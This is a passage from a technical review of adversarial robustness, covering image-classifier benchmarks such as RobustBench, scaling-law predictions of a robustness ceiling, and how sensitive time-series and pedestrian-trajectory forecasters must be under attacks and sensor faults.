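where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the first term. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

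The formula does not predict the robustness of real networks well. For $d=250$, it puts a random image at least 21.7 away from the set, while a change within the usual limit of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. Attacks on the most robust networks should then almost never work, yet they still change the predicted class of about a fifth of the test images. This mismatch does not refute the formula, because photographs are not random images and an attack does not need to reach 90% confidence. But lowering the dimension to 250 is not enough to make a network robust.

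Low dimension may not be necessary for partial robustness. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was still 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. Much of the drop in dimension appeared only in more robust networks.

Other limitations matter less. The search failed for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken too much computation. The neighbour estimates had not levelled off at a million samples, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same as the sample grew.

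Salvatore and colleagues also argue that their result counts against the brittle-features account, because robust networks compress their whole accepted set rather than merely ignoring particular features. This is unconvincing because a network that relies on faint patterns will accept almost any image with the right pattern added, so its accepted set should shrink once it stops relying on them. A better test would be to train without any attacks, penalise high dimension directly, and see whether accuracy under AutoAttack rises.

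### Adversarial examples among real data

Many explanations place adversarial examples off the data manifold, the surface near which real images lie. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this idea on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one, so every image corresponds to a letter, a font and the amounts of each transformation.

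The attack changed the pixels within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Among all the images that the same letter and font could produce under any settings, the closest to the attacked image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues next attacked the settings used to draw each letter, rather than changing its pixels directly. Such an attack can only produce another genuine picture of the same letter. It still fooled the networks, although these adversarial examples were significantly harder to find. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a generative model on each class to approximate the unknown manifold. The resulting changes were visibly meaningful, such as the removal of a handwritten 8's tail. The evidence from these datasets is weaker because a generative model sometimes produces images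 that do not belong to the real data.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning the attack merely finds real inputs that the network would get wrong anyway. Training on them improved accuracy on new data. More training data did not make a network more vulnerable to the usual pixel attacks, which counts against the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict.

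A defence that only detects or removes unnatural patterns therefore cannot eliminate all adversarial examples. It could stop attacks that leave the data manifold, but a real image that the network gets wrong contains nothing unnatural to detect.

### Progress on RobustBench

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still rely on adversarial training. As of spring 2026, the top RobustBench entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows it with some earlier entries, all evaluated under AutoAttack.

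| Year | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The higher robust accuracy of 75.28%, which Bunzel lists as the best, fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack. It belongs to a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an extra operation that filters its internal features. The stronger attack replaced this operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Another leaderboard network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also tried adversarial examples computed against a related network.

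The top score has not changed since 2024, but this may reflect how the leaderboard is run as much as a lack of progress in the field. Its code had last been changed on 31 March when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it at the end of August 2025. The rules also exclude some defences. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only networks that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation at test time. They argue that other defences often make attacks harder without making the network more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

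A high rank is also weak evidence that a network can handle changes outside the perturbation set. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But a forecasting model could face a similar case if real sensor faults differ from the attacks used in training.

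### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. Adversarial training is expensive, because computing a ten-step attack for each batch makes a training step about nine times as costly. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For perfect synthetic images, one of them is

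$$L(N,M)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $M$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Poorer synthetic images raise this floor.

The fit implied that earlier leading networks were too large for the computing power used to train them. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data, reached 71.59%, about one point above the previous best method, which had used 267 million weights and the same amount of training computation.

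In the long run, robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The best network had used just over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates the curve by a factor of almost a billion. It is a good reason to expect slow progress from scaling alone, but weak evidence for the exact limit on accuracy. A more efficient training method would also follow a different curve.

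To find out why there should be a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people got about 64% right on average. Their overall accuracy would be 90.46% if they classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who was confident, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack led the network and most of the labellers to the same wrong answer, in some cases because it had changed the image into a fairly clear picture of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

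The study was small, the labellers knew its purpose, and the attacks were not designed to fool them. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. But the invalid images show that a change within the usual limit of 8/255 can alter the right answer. The earlier objection from human vision assumed that it cannot, so the objection holds for most CIFAR-10 images but fails for a minority. Attacks on robust networks are more likely to mislead people than attacks on ordinary ones, so the benchmark becomes less fair as networks become more robust.

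### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared each of 186 defended networks with several undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended networks' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Part of this gap comes from the defended networks' older or smaller designs. The average gap was 7.6 points when the undefended networks had the same or a similar design.

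| Dataset and limit | Average loss against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 17.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so telling the classes apart probably depends more on fine detail. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for most of the networks. For the ten networks with an exact match, the loss was 14.0 points.

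The averages include many old defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks were 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy. Designers can also give up some robustness to regain clean accuracy. One RobustBench entry combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

### Which explanation the progress supports

Between 2018 and 2024, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points on the same kind of test images and with the same perturbation limit. If a strict geometric limit exists for this dataset, it must therefore lie above roughly 74%, unless AutoAttack greatly overestimates the best networks. The human study suggests that it lies much higher. Invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points that the best network still lacks, so most of its remaining errors are on images that people can classify.

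The gains in robustness favour explanations based on what networks learn over explanations based on high-dimensional space itself. They came from adversarial training with better methods and far more images, which fits the view that robust weights exist but ordinary training does not find them. This also fits the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. The results give little support to the superposition account, since a smaller network with more data beat a larger one, although that comparison did not isolate the effect of size.

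A milder form of the brittle-features account also fits the measurements. The account predicts a loss of clean accuracy, and Bunzel found one almost everywhere. But clean accuracy on RobustBench rose from 87.14% to 93.68% while robust accuracy was also rising, which should have been much harder if brittle patterns were essential for classifying these photographs. They look more like a substitute for robust patterns that takes less data and computing power to learn. A network with enough of both can learn the robust patterns and largely do without the brittle ones.

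## How sensitive an accurate forecast has to be

A good image classifier should almost always ignore a small change to a photograph, but a forecasting model often has to change its prediction when its input changes slightly, because the small change can reflect a different situation. For example, if a pedestrian's last recorded step points towards the road instead of along the pavement, the right forecast changes.

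To separate a justified response from a flaw, write $F(x)$ for the best forecast that the history $x$ allows and $e(x)$ for the model's own error, so that the model outputs $f(x)=F(x)+e(x)$. A change $\delta$ to the history then changes the output by

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\big[F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big]+\big[e(x+\delta)-e(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the sensitivity an accurate forecast must have, and the second is the model's sensitivity beyond that. For a classifier, the first bracket is zero by the definition of an adversarial example.

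The right forecast for a changed history depends on why the history changed. If a driver really swerves, the new history is true and the right forecast is $F(x+\delta)$. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts the data before they reach the forecaster. The true history is then still $x$, so the right forecast is still $F(x)$ and any deviation from it is an error.

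Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) show how easily researchers can confuse the two cases in traffic. Suppose a car intends to turn left in front of an automated vehicle, and an attack alters the car's recent path until the automated vehicle's model predicts no left turn. The car may no longer be able to turn left from the altered path. If so, the attack appears to have fooled the model, although the new forecast is correct.

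### Extrapolating a walk

Even a forecaster without a neural network can be very sensitive. Suppose a camera records a pedestrian's position every 0.4 s, and a forecaster uses eight positions, $x_1$ to $x_8$, to predict the position 12 steps (4.8 s) after $x_8$. The figures in this example are a worked calculation, not published results.

One simple rule repeats the last step 12 times:

$$\hat x_{20}=x_8+12\,(x_8-x_7)=13x_8-12x_7 .$$

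If both positions are off by 0.1 m in opposite directions, the forecast moves by 25 × 0.1 m, or 2.5 m. Another rule fits a least-squares line through all eight positions and extends it. Its weights run from −1.17 on the oldest position to 1.42 on the newest. Their absolute values add up to 5.9, so an error of 0.1 m in each position moves the forecast by at most 0.59 m.

The fitted line is much steadier but slower to reflect a real turn. Suppose the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, turns 90 degrees at the seventh position and keeps walking.

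| | Last two positions | Line through all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift from errors of up to 0.1 m per position | 2.5 m | 0.59 m |
| Typical shift along one axis from random errors of 0.1 m | 1.8 m | 0.24 m |
| Forecast error after the turn, with perfect data | 0 m | 9.2 m |

The line fully matches the new direction only when all eight positions lie on the new path, 2.8 s after the turn. The two-position rule takes 0.4 s.

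The turn also shows how sensitive an accurate forecast has to be. The records of this pedestrian and one who walks straight on differ only in the eighth position, by 0.79 m, but 12 steps later the two pedestrians are 10.3 m apart. To predict both paths accurately, a forecaster has to magnify the difference by 13, whereas the fitted line can magnify a change by at most 5.9. A forecaster trained to be as steady as the line therefore loses accuracy on sharp turns.

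The two-position rule amplifies changes in its input by well over a factor of 13 only when the last two positions are shifted in opposite directions, as in a zigzag. Few people would keep moving in the direction of a zigzag's last step for another 4.8 s, so much of the 2.5 m shift is probably unnecessary for an accurate forecast.

Corrupted data also cause errors that no model can avoid. Suppose two pedestrians walk straight along the same path until the last recorded step, when one drifts 0.2 m sideways. If that pedestrian keeps drifting at the same rate and the other walks straight on, they are 2.6 m apart after 12 more steps. An attacker who can move each recorded position by up to 0.1 m can make the two records identical, so any single forecast from that record is at least 1.3 m wrong for one of the pedestrians.

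### What counts as a failed forecast

Definitions of forecast robustness differ mainly in what they compare the changed forecast with. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which tests large forecasting models, defines an adversarial example as a changed input that moves the output far from the model's original forecast. *INTARG* (2026), which tests attacks on live data streams, defines robustness as keeping predictive performance under attack high relative to performance on clean data.

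An attack can succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another. If a forecast is 1 m too far left and an attack moves it 1 m to the right, the attack succeeds by the first definition, although it has made the forecast exactly correct. Comparing forecasts with the true future avoids this problem, but the researcher must then know the true future after the change. That is easy when the data are corrupted and harder when the movement itself really changes.

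Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, gave a more general definition that allows for justified changes. Their forecaster outputs a probability distribution for each future time. They pair a change of the input, $T_X$, with the change of the output that should go with it, $T_Y$, and ask that

$$f(T_X(x))\approx T_Y(f(x)).$$

For instance, if the input change moves a whole path 1 m east, the output change should move the forecast 1 m east.

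A forecaster is $\varepsilon$–$\eta$ robust at $x$ if every input change smaller than $\eta$ leaves the forecast distribution at each future time within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The gap between the two distributions is their Wasserstein distance, the average absolute difference between matching quantiles. If a normal forecast keeps its mean but its standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.4, while the difference in means is zero.

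Yoon and colleagues require the forecast to stay the same after small additions to the input. A model that gives the same forecast for every history meets this requirement, so the requirement is useful only together with a test of accuracy on clean data.

Their other case is the arrival of a new reading. Suppose a shop has forecast its daily sales for the next month. If the first day's sales are close to the forecast, the forecasts for the remaining days should hardly change. Yoon and colleagues tested this with DeepAR, a widely used forecasting network, by adding a new reading that ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The further the reading was from the true value, the more the later forecasts changed. This is a flaw if the reading is false, but a forecaster should react strongly if sales really do rise tenfold.

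Models that forecast pedestrian paths often output several possible paths, so researchers have to decide how many must be right. *TrajRS* (2026) uses two definitions. The first requires only the path closest to the truth to stay within a safety threshold, while the second requires every predicted path to do so. A model can satisfy the first by spreading its paths widely, but this gives a vehicle little help in deciding where it is safe to drive. Under the second, a model fails if it correctly predicts two possible futures that are far apart.

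*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) instead computes bounds that a smoothed forecast is guaranteed to stay within as long as the input change stays within a given L2 radius. These bounds limit the total change in the forecast, but they don't separate the change needed for accuracy from the excess.

### Chaos and repeated forecasts

In some systems, the required sensitivity grows exponentially with the forecast period. Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system move apart roughly as

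$$\|\delta(t)\|\approx\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential separation. Vejendla (2025), in *Learning to Predict Chaos*, uses this law to estimate how long a forecast stays within a tolerance $\eta$ if it starts with an error $\varepsilon$:

$$T\approx\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}.$$

A standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of moving air. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 7.6 time units. An initial error of 0.000001 takes only twice as long to grow to 1.

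An accurate forecast 7.6 time units ahead must therefore magnify small differences about a thousandfold. If a defence prevented this, the model would give nearly the same forecast for states whose futures are far apart. The exponential law is only an approximation, though, and Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, calls it a shorthand with obvious limits. In the Lorenz system, for example, the separation stops growing once it is about as large as the region in which the system moves.

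Kent also measured how much an attack grows inside ResNet18, an image network. A change of 0.0001 in the input grew by a factor of about 747 by the time it reached the output. An accurate Lorenz forecast 7.3 time units ahead has to magnify initial differences by the same factor. Classifying the photographs did not require such growth, because their correct labels had not changed, although the scale of a network's output scores is partly arbitrary. A large magnification is therefore evidence of a flaw only if the task requires less.

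Many forecasters predict one step, add the prediction to the history and predict the next step from it. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, give the mathematics for the layers of a network, and it applies equally to repeated forecasts. If the matrix $J_k$ contains the sensitivities of step $k$, the sensitivity after $n$ steps is the product

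$$J=J_nJ_{n-1}\cdots J_1 .$$

A small excess in sensitivity at each step can therefore compound into a large one. If the real system magnifies a difference by a factor of 1.1 at each step and the model magnifies it by 1.2, then after 12 steps the difference has grown by a factor of 3.1 in the system and 8.9 in the model. The model is then nearly three times as sensitive as it should be.

Multiplying the worst cases of the individual steps can greatly overestimate how much a forecast magnifies errors. One step of the two-position rule, $\hat x_9=2x_8-x_7$, magnifies them by up to 3. Twelve steps would magnify them by up to $3^{12}$, or 531,441, if the worst cases could all coincide. The true maximum is 25, because much of the effect cancels.

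The model also makes a new error at each step. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and magnifies earlier errors by a factor of 1.2, the total after 12 steps can reach 0.40, whereas the first error alone would grow to only 0.07. Vejendla's formula includes only one error, so it can overestimate how long a forecast remains usable.

Training can make the problem worse through exposure bias, which Yoon and colleagues describe. The model learns from true histories but has to continue from its own predictions when it is used. These predictions may differ from anything in the training data, and the resulting errors carry over into later steps. A model that outputs the whole future at once avoids this feedback, but to be accurate it must still be as sensitive to its input as the system it predicts.

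Vejendla tried to make forecasts usable for longer by training a model first on regular systems and then on increasingly chaotic ones. On sunspot counts, the model forecast an average of 36.1 steps before its error passed 10% of the data's standard deviation, compared with 25.6 steps for a model trained on the same systems in random order. Vejendla suggests that the ordering makes a model more resilient to the growth of errors. The ordering may well reduce the model's own errors and excess sensitivity, but training cannot change the real system's exponent.

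Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise large exponents during training to make classifiers more robust, and tested this on two-dimensional toy data. A forecaster would need a penalty that applies only to growth beyond that of the real system. For a simulated system, researchers could compute the exponents of both the system and the model and penalise the difference.

### The number of inputs

One pedestrian's past is only 16 numbers, too few for the concentration theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to guarantee anything, so high dimension is a poor explanation for why a model with no other input is vulnerable. The two-position rule uses just four numbers and still magnifies errors 25 times, because it predicts so far ahead.

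Other sequence models have many more inputs. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) uses nine classification datasets, with 30 to 1,200 numbers per record. A trajectory predictor often receives the past trajectories of everyone nearby, which comes to 320 numbers for 20 people, and a map can add thousands.

In the earlier example, where two classes each fill half of a sphere, the theorem guarantees that at least 75% of points lie within 0.1 of the other class when each point consists of 320 numbers, and at least 99.7% when each consists of 1,200. Real records do not fill a sphere evenly. For example, if people walk at a nearly steady speed, a starting point and a velocity describe most of each path, so four numbers carry nearly all the information in a path recorded as 16 numbers.

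The other 12 dimensions may still help an attacker, because they contain zigzags and other patterns that hardly occur in the training data. Melamed and colleagues proved that ordinary training can leave a network sensitive in directions where its data never vary. This explanation requires the input to have many more dimensions than the data vary along, but not thousands of dimensions.

### Why norms fit time series badly

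Suppose a record has 100 readings, all zero except for one spike of height 1. Delaying the spike by one reading changes the record by an L2 distance of 1.41, while deleting it changes the record by only 1. In a heart trace, a missing beat may matter far more than a slightly late one, so L2 distance can rank the two changes in the wrong order.

A time-warping distance stretches or compresses parts of one series to match the other before comparing them. It gives 0 for the delayed spike and 1 for the missing one, so it suits tasks in which timing does not affect the label. It is less suited to forecasting, because timing affects where an object is at a given time. At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian who walks the same path 0.4 s later is 0.56 m behind.

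Belkhouja and Doppa found that common attack sizes can be larger than the gap between classes. In Chlorine Concentration, a dataset with three classes, some series from different classes lie within an L2 distance of 0.3, which is about the average size of a one-step attack's changes. An attack of this size could turn one series into a genuine example of another class. A few close pairs do not show that this happens often, but a limit of 0.3 is clearly too large for some inputs.

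Their alternative is to limit changes in summary statistics. For each statistic $S_i$, an adversarial example $X_{\text{adv}}$ of a series $X$ has to satisfy

$$\|S_i(X_{\text{adv}})-S_i(X)\|_\infty\le\epsilon_i .$$

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness (asymmetry) or the kurtosis (weight of extreme values), computed separately for each sensor channel. The attack replaces each reading $X$ with $a_0+a_1X+a_2X^2$, with the coefficients $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ chosen for each reading so that the classifier mislabels the series while the statistics stay close to their original values. An attacker can reuse the same coefficients on many series.

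Adding such examples to the training data raised clean accuracy from 90% to 97% for one network on the Synthetic Control dataset, and from 83% to 96% for another on Chlorine Concentration. Training on norm-limited attacks lowered clean accuracy overall. Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that norm-limited attacks often produce examples with the wrong label. That is plausible, but adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where most labels remain correct.

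The statistical limits also have a serious weakness, because all these statistics ignore the order of the readings. Synthetic Control includes a class of rising series and a class of falling ones. Reversing a rising series produces a falling one with the same mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness and kurtosis, so the limits allow a change that alters the correct label. The limits are even less suitable for a forecaster, since a reversed path leads in the opposite direction.

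Belkhouja and Doppa's certificate has the same weakness. It is supposed to guarantee that the label stays the same as long as no channel's mean moves by more than $\delta$. Their algorithm adds random noise centred on zero to thousands of copies of a series, adds noise centred on a shifted mean to thousands more, and classifies them all. It then calculates $\delta$ from the shares of the two most frequent classes. On WISDM, a set of motion-sensor records of six activities, about 28% of test inputs received a $\delta$ of at least 1.

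The guarantee cannot hold as stated, because even with $\delta=0$ it would require a classifier to give the same label to every series with the same mean, including a rising series and its reversal. The proof covers a narrower case, in which noise and a constant shift are added to each channel. It also uses the covariance matrix of the noise where the standard formula uses the inverse. For a single reading with a noise variance of 0.1, this makes $\delta$ ten times too large, so the published values are not reliable evidence of robustness.

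### Limits from motion and timing

For vehicles, physics provides a better limit on attacks than summary statistics. Suppose an attack moves successive positions 0.1 m to the left, right and left again. If positions are recorded every 0.4 s, this changes the acceleration by 2.5 m/s². If they are recorded every 0.1 s, the same shifts change it by 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity and more than any ordinary car can achieve. A limit on how far each position can move therefore needs to specify the recording interval.

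Some attacks scale down the changes to positions until speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) fall within the range of the original data. Schumann and colleagues change the car's controls instead. They work out its acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of its path from the recorded positions, alter these within limits, and recompute speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ step by step:

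$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\kappa_t\,\Delta t .$$

They do this for the future as well as the past, so that the car can still complete its original manoeuvre and a forecast that rules it out is wrong. These limits suit an attacker who drives the car, but a faulty sensor or someone who edits the data can produce jumps that no car could make.

Time also limits an attacker who edits data. If a forecaster takes the latest eight positions and updates at every step, each position appears in eight successive forecasts. An attack optimised separately for each forecast may give the same position eight different values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the same change to a reading wherever it appears. *INTARG* restricts the attack to a small buffer of data because an attacker on a live stream cannot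 wait for the complete history.

Requiring one change per reading greatly restricts how an attacker can shift the two-position rule's forecasts. An attacker with a limit of 0.1 m can still move every forecast by 2.5 m, but only by alternating between left and right. To push the forecasts steadily to one side, the attacker would have to keep increasing the error in the readings, which would soon reach the limit. Over a long record, the average shift to one side cannot exceed about 0.1 m.

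## Attack and fault experiments on time-series models

For a rule that extrapolates the last two positions, simple arithmetic shows how much of its sensitivity is necessary for an accurate forecast. Nobody can calculate this for a trained network on real data, because nobody knows the best possible forecast, so experiments measure the network's total response to a change in its input. That response is easier to interpret alongside the harm done by random noise of the same size and the response of a simple, unlearned rule to the same inputs, but few experiments include both comparisons.

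### Early attacks on classifiers

In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked deep networks that classify time series, and in 2020 Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasters that output probability distributions. According to *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, this early work showed that time-series models are vulnerable, but it mostly covered small models or narrow domains.

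In an early study, *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each of 42 datasets of sensor readings, heart traces and other body signals. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares series by time-warping distance and has no weights and no gradient for an attacker to follow.

Karim and colleagues got around this by distillation. They trained a small network to imitate the classifier's answers, then trained a second network to alter series so that the small network misclassified them. They counted how many altered series also fooled the original classifier. In the black-box version, the attacker saw only the classifier's predicted labels and had no access to its training data.

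The attacks found adversarial examples on all 42 datasets, but a single success was enough to count a dataset as susceptible. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found none when they aimed for the first class. When they aimed for the second class, the four attacks found 9, 3, 1 and 37. The attack that used the convolutional network's gradients found significantly more examples than the others.

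Some of the changes were also large, because the attack penalised the size of a change without limiting it. On Chlorine Concentration, the black-box attack on the convolutional network produced 402 adversarial examples with a mean squared change of 0.269, or about 0.52 per reading. Belkhouja and Doppa found series of different classes in this dataset only 0.3 apart in total L2 distance. If both studies scaled the data the same way, some of the 402 altered series may really belong to another class.

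A nearest-neighbour classifier that failed under small changes to its input would be good evidence against explanations based on how neural networks train or store features, since it does neither. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers can be robust if they have enough training points. But when training series are few and changes are large, an altered series can easily end up closer to a training series from the wrong class. The experiment therefore shows that classical methods are also vulnerable, but it cannot show why.

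### Worst-case changes and random noise

Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the direction of a change matters much. If a forecast is a weighted sum of $n$ readings with weights $w_i$, an attacker who can change each reading by $\epsilon$ can shift it by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, as in the linear argument. Random noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ typically shifts it by $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The attacker's advantage is therefore

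$$R=\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},\qquad 1\le R\le\sqrt n .$$

$R$ is 1 if the forecast depends on a single reading and $\sqrt n$ if it depends equally on all $n$ readings. It is 1.4 for the rule that extrapolates the last two positions and 2.4 for a line fitted to all eight. Its maximum is 9.8 for 96 readings and 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

If $R$ is low, ordinary noise does almost as much harm as an attack, so the accumulation of many small effects cannot be the main problem. A high $R$ is harder to interpret because dense brittle features, high dimension and superposition all predict it.

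Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, made this comparison for eight forecasters on five datasets. Four were general language models, including GPT-4, that received the readings as text and continued the sequence. The others included TimeGPT, a large model trained only on time series, and two smaller networks, iTransformer and TimesNet, trained in the ordinary way on each dataset. Every model received 96 readings and forecast the next 48. The attack and the noise were both 2% of the dataset's mean value in size. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the 40 combinations.

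| Forecaster and data | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| Mistral, Istanbul traffic | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
| iTransformer, Istanbul traffic | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| TimeGPT, transformer temperature | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

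The attack did more harm than noise in 34 of the 40 combinations, equal harm in two and less in four. The median increase in error was about 17% for the attack and 5% for noise. Differences of a few percent mean little, since noise sometimes lowered the error.

So the direction of a change matters, but far less than it did for the MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues. One likely reason is that the attack is weak. It adds a small random signal to the history, requests a new forecast, and measures how much closer the forecast has moved to a chosen target. It then divides this number by each entry of the random signal and uses the sign of each result to decide which way to move the corresponding reading. These signs can only match the random signal's signs or reverse all of them. As published, each step therefore chooses between two opposite random directions, and a proper gradient search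 could probably do much more harm.

The limit of 2% of the mean is also too large for some datasets. Major exchange rates rarely move by 2% in a day, so a change of this size is large compared with the movements a forecaster has to interpret. The attack typically raised the error most on the exchange-rate dataset.

Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than the two smaller networks. The averages support this, but the smaller networks were trained on each full dataset, while most of the other models were not trained on it at all. The experiment therefore can't show whether the difference in robustness comes from the type of model or from training on the data. It also gives no reason to prefer the brittle-features account to the geometric one.

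### Gradient attacks on pretrained forecasters

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested stronger attacks on six forecasters that had been trained on many kinds of data, but not further trained on the test datasets. TimesFM, Google's forecaster, did worst. Averaged over several perturbation limits, PGD raised its error by 15 to 49 times the clean error, depending on the dataset. A gradient-free search that tries one direction at a time raised it by only 1 to 4 times the clean error, so the model's apparent fragility depends heavily on the attack.

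The opposite happened with TimeMoE, which sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. PGD raised its error by between 4% and 81%, but the gradient-free search raised it more on all eight datasets, by between 37% and 160%. A gradient attack that does less harm than a cruder one is a sign of hidden gradients. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* acknowledges that the subnetworks may disrupt the gradient but still suggests that such sparse designs may improve robustness, which these results do not support.

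The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger. The model was trained on several tasks at once, and the gradient-free search raised its error by at most 23%. However, PGD raised it by up to 146%, and one model is not enough to show that training on several tasks made it more robust.

The abstract's description of the perturbations as "minimal" is also generous. The limits in the main comparison ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input series, so for a series with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker could move each reading by up to a full standard deviation. Because variance is in squared units, the relative size of the limit depends on the scale of the data. If the standard deviation is 10, the largest limit is 100, or ten standard deviations, but if it is 0.1, the largest limit is only a tenth of one. Unless the data were standardised first, the results for different datasets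 are not comparable.

Three of the findings seem to bear on the cause:

- The forecasts were most sensitive to the latest readings. An accurate forecast often has to be, as the pedestrian who turns at the last moment shows, so this does not indicate a flaw.
- Extending the history from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy but raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. This looks like an effect of dimension. But the attacker could change half of the readings in each case, so the number of changed readings also rose from 64 to 256. A test that kept this number fixed would be more informative.
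- Larger versions of a model were usually more vulnerable to gradient attacks. The superposition account would predict the reverse if the number of stored features stayed the same, but a larger model may store more features. TimesFM was an exception, and attacks without gradients showed no consistent effect of size.

The attacks could also steer forecasts towards a chosen curve, such as the original forecast turned upside down or with a steady drift added. Changing the whole curve was easier than changing a short stretch of it. Steering forecasts this way is only the first half of a relabelling test for forecasters. The second half, training a new forecaster on the altered histories, was not done, so the results don't show whether the patterns the attacks exploit help to predict real data.

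### Structural faults and the robustness ratio

Sensors also fail without an attacker. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity and weather records. Each forecaster received the same 336-step history twice, once clean and once with a simulated fault, and had to predict the same true future. The faults were of four kinds:

1. A brief spike, burst or shift in one series, with its timing distorted.
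2. A shock to several series that normally move together, with false delays, strengths or signs.
3. A new trend, cycle and level of volatility, with blocks of readings missing around the change.
4. An error in one sensor that spreads to related series and makes them lose readings.

The program that creates the faults chooses where to put them by scoring each stretch of the history. It favours stretches near a change in behaviour or a peak, stretches with a lot of movement, and stretches whose removal most changes a reference model's forecast.

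The robustness ratio compares the mean squared error (MSE) with and without the fault:

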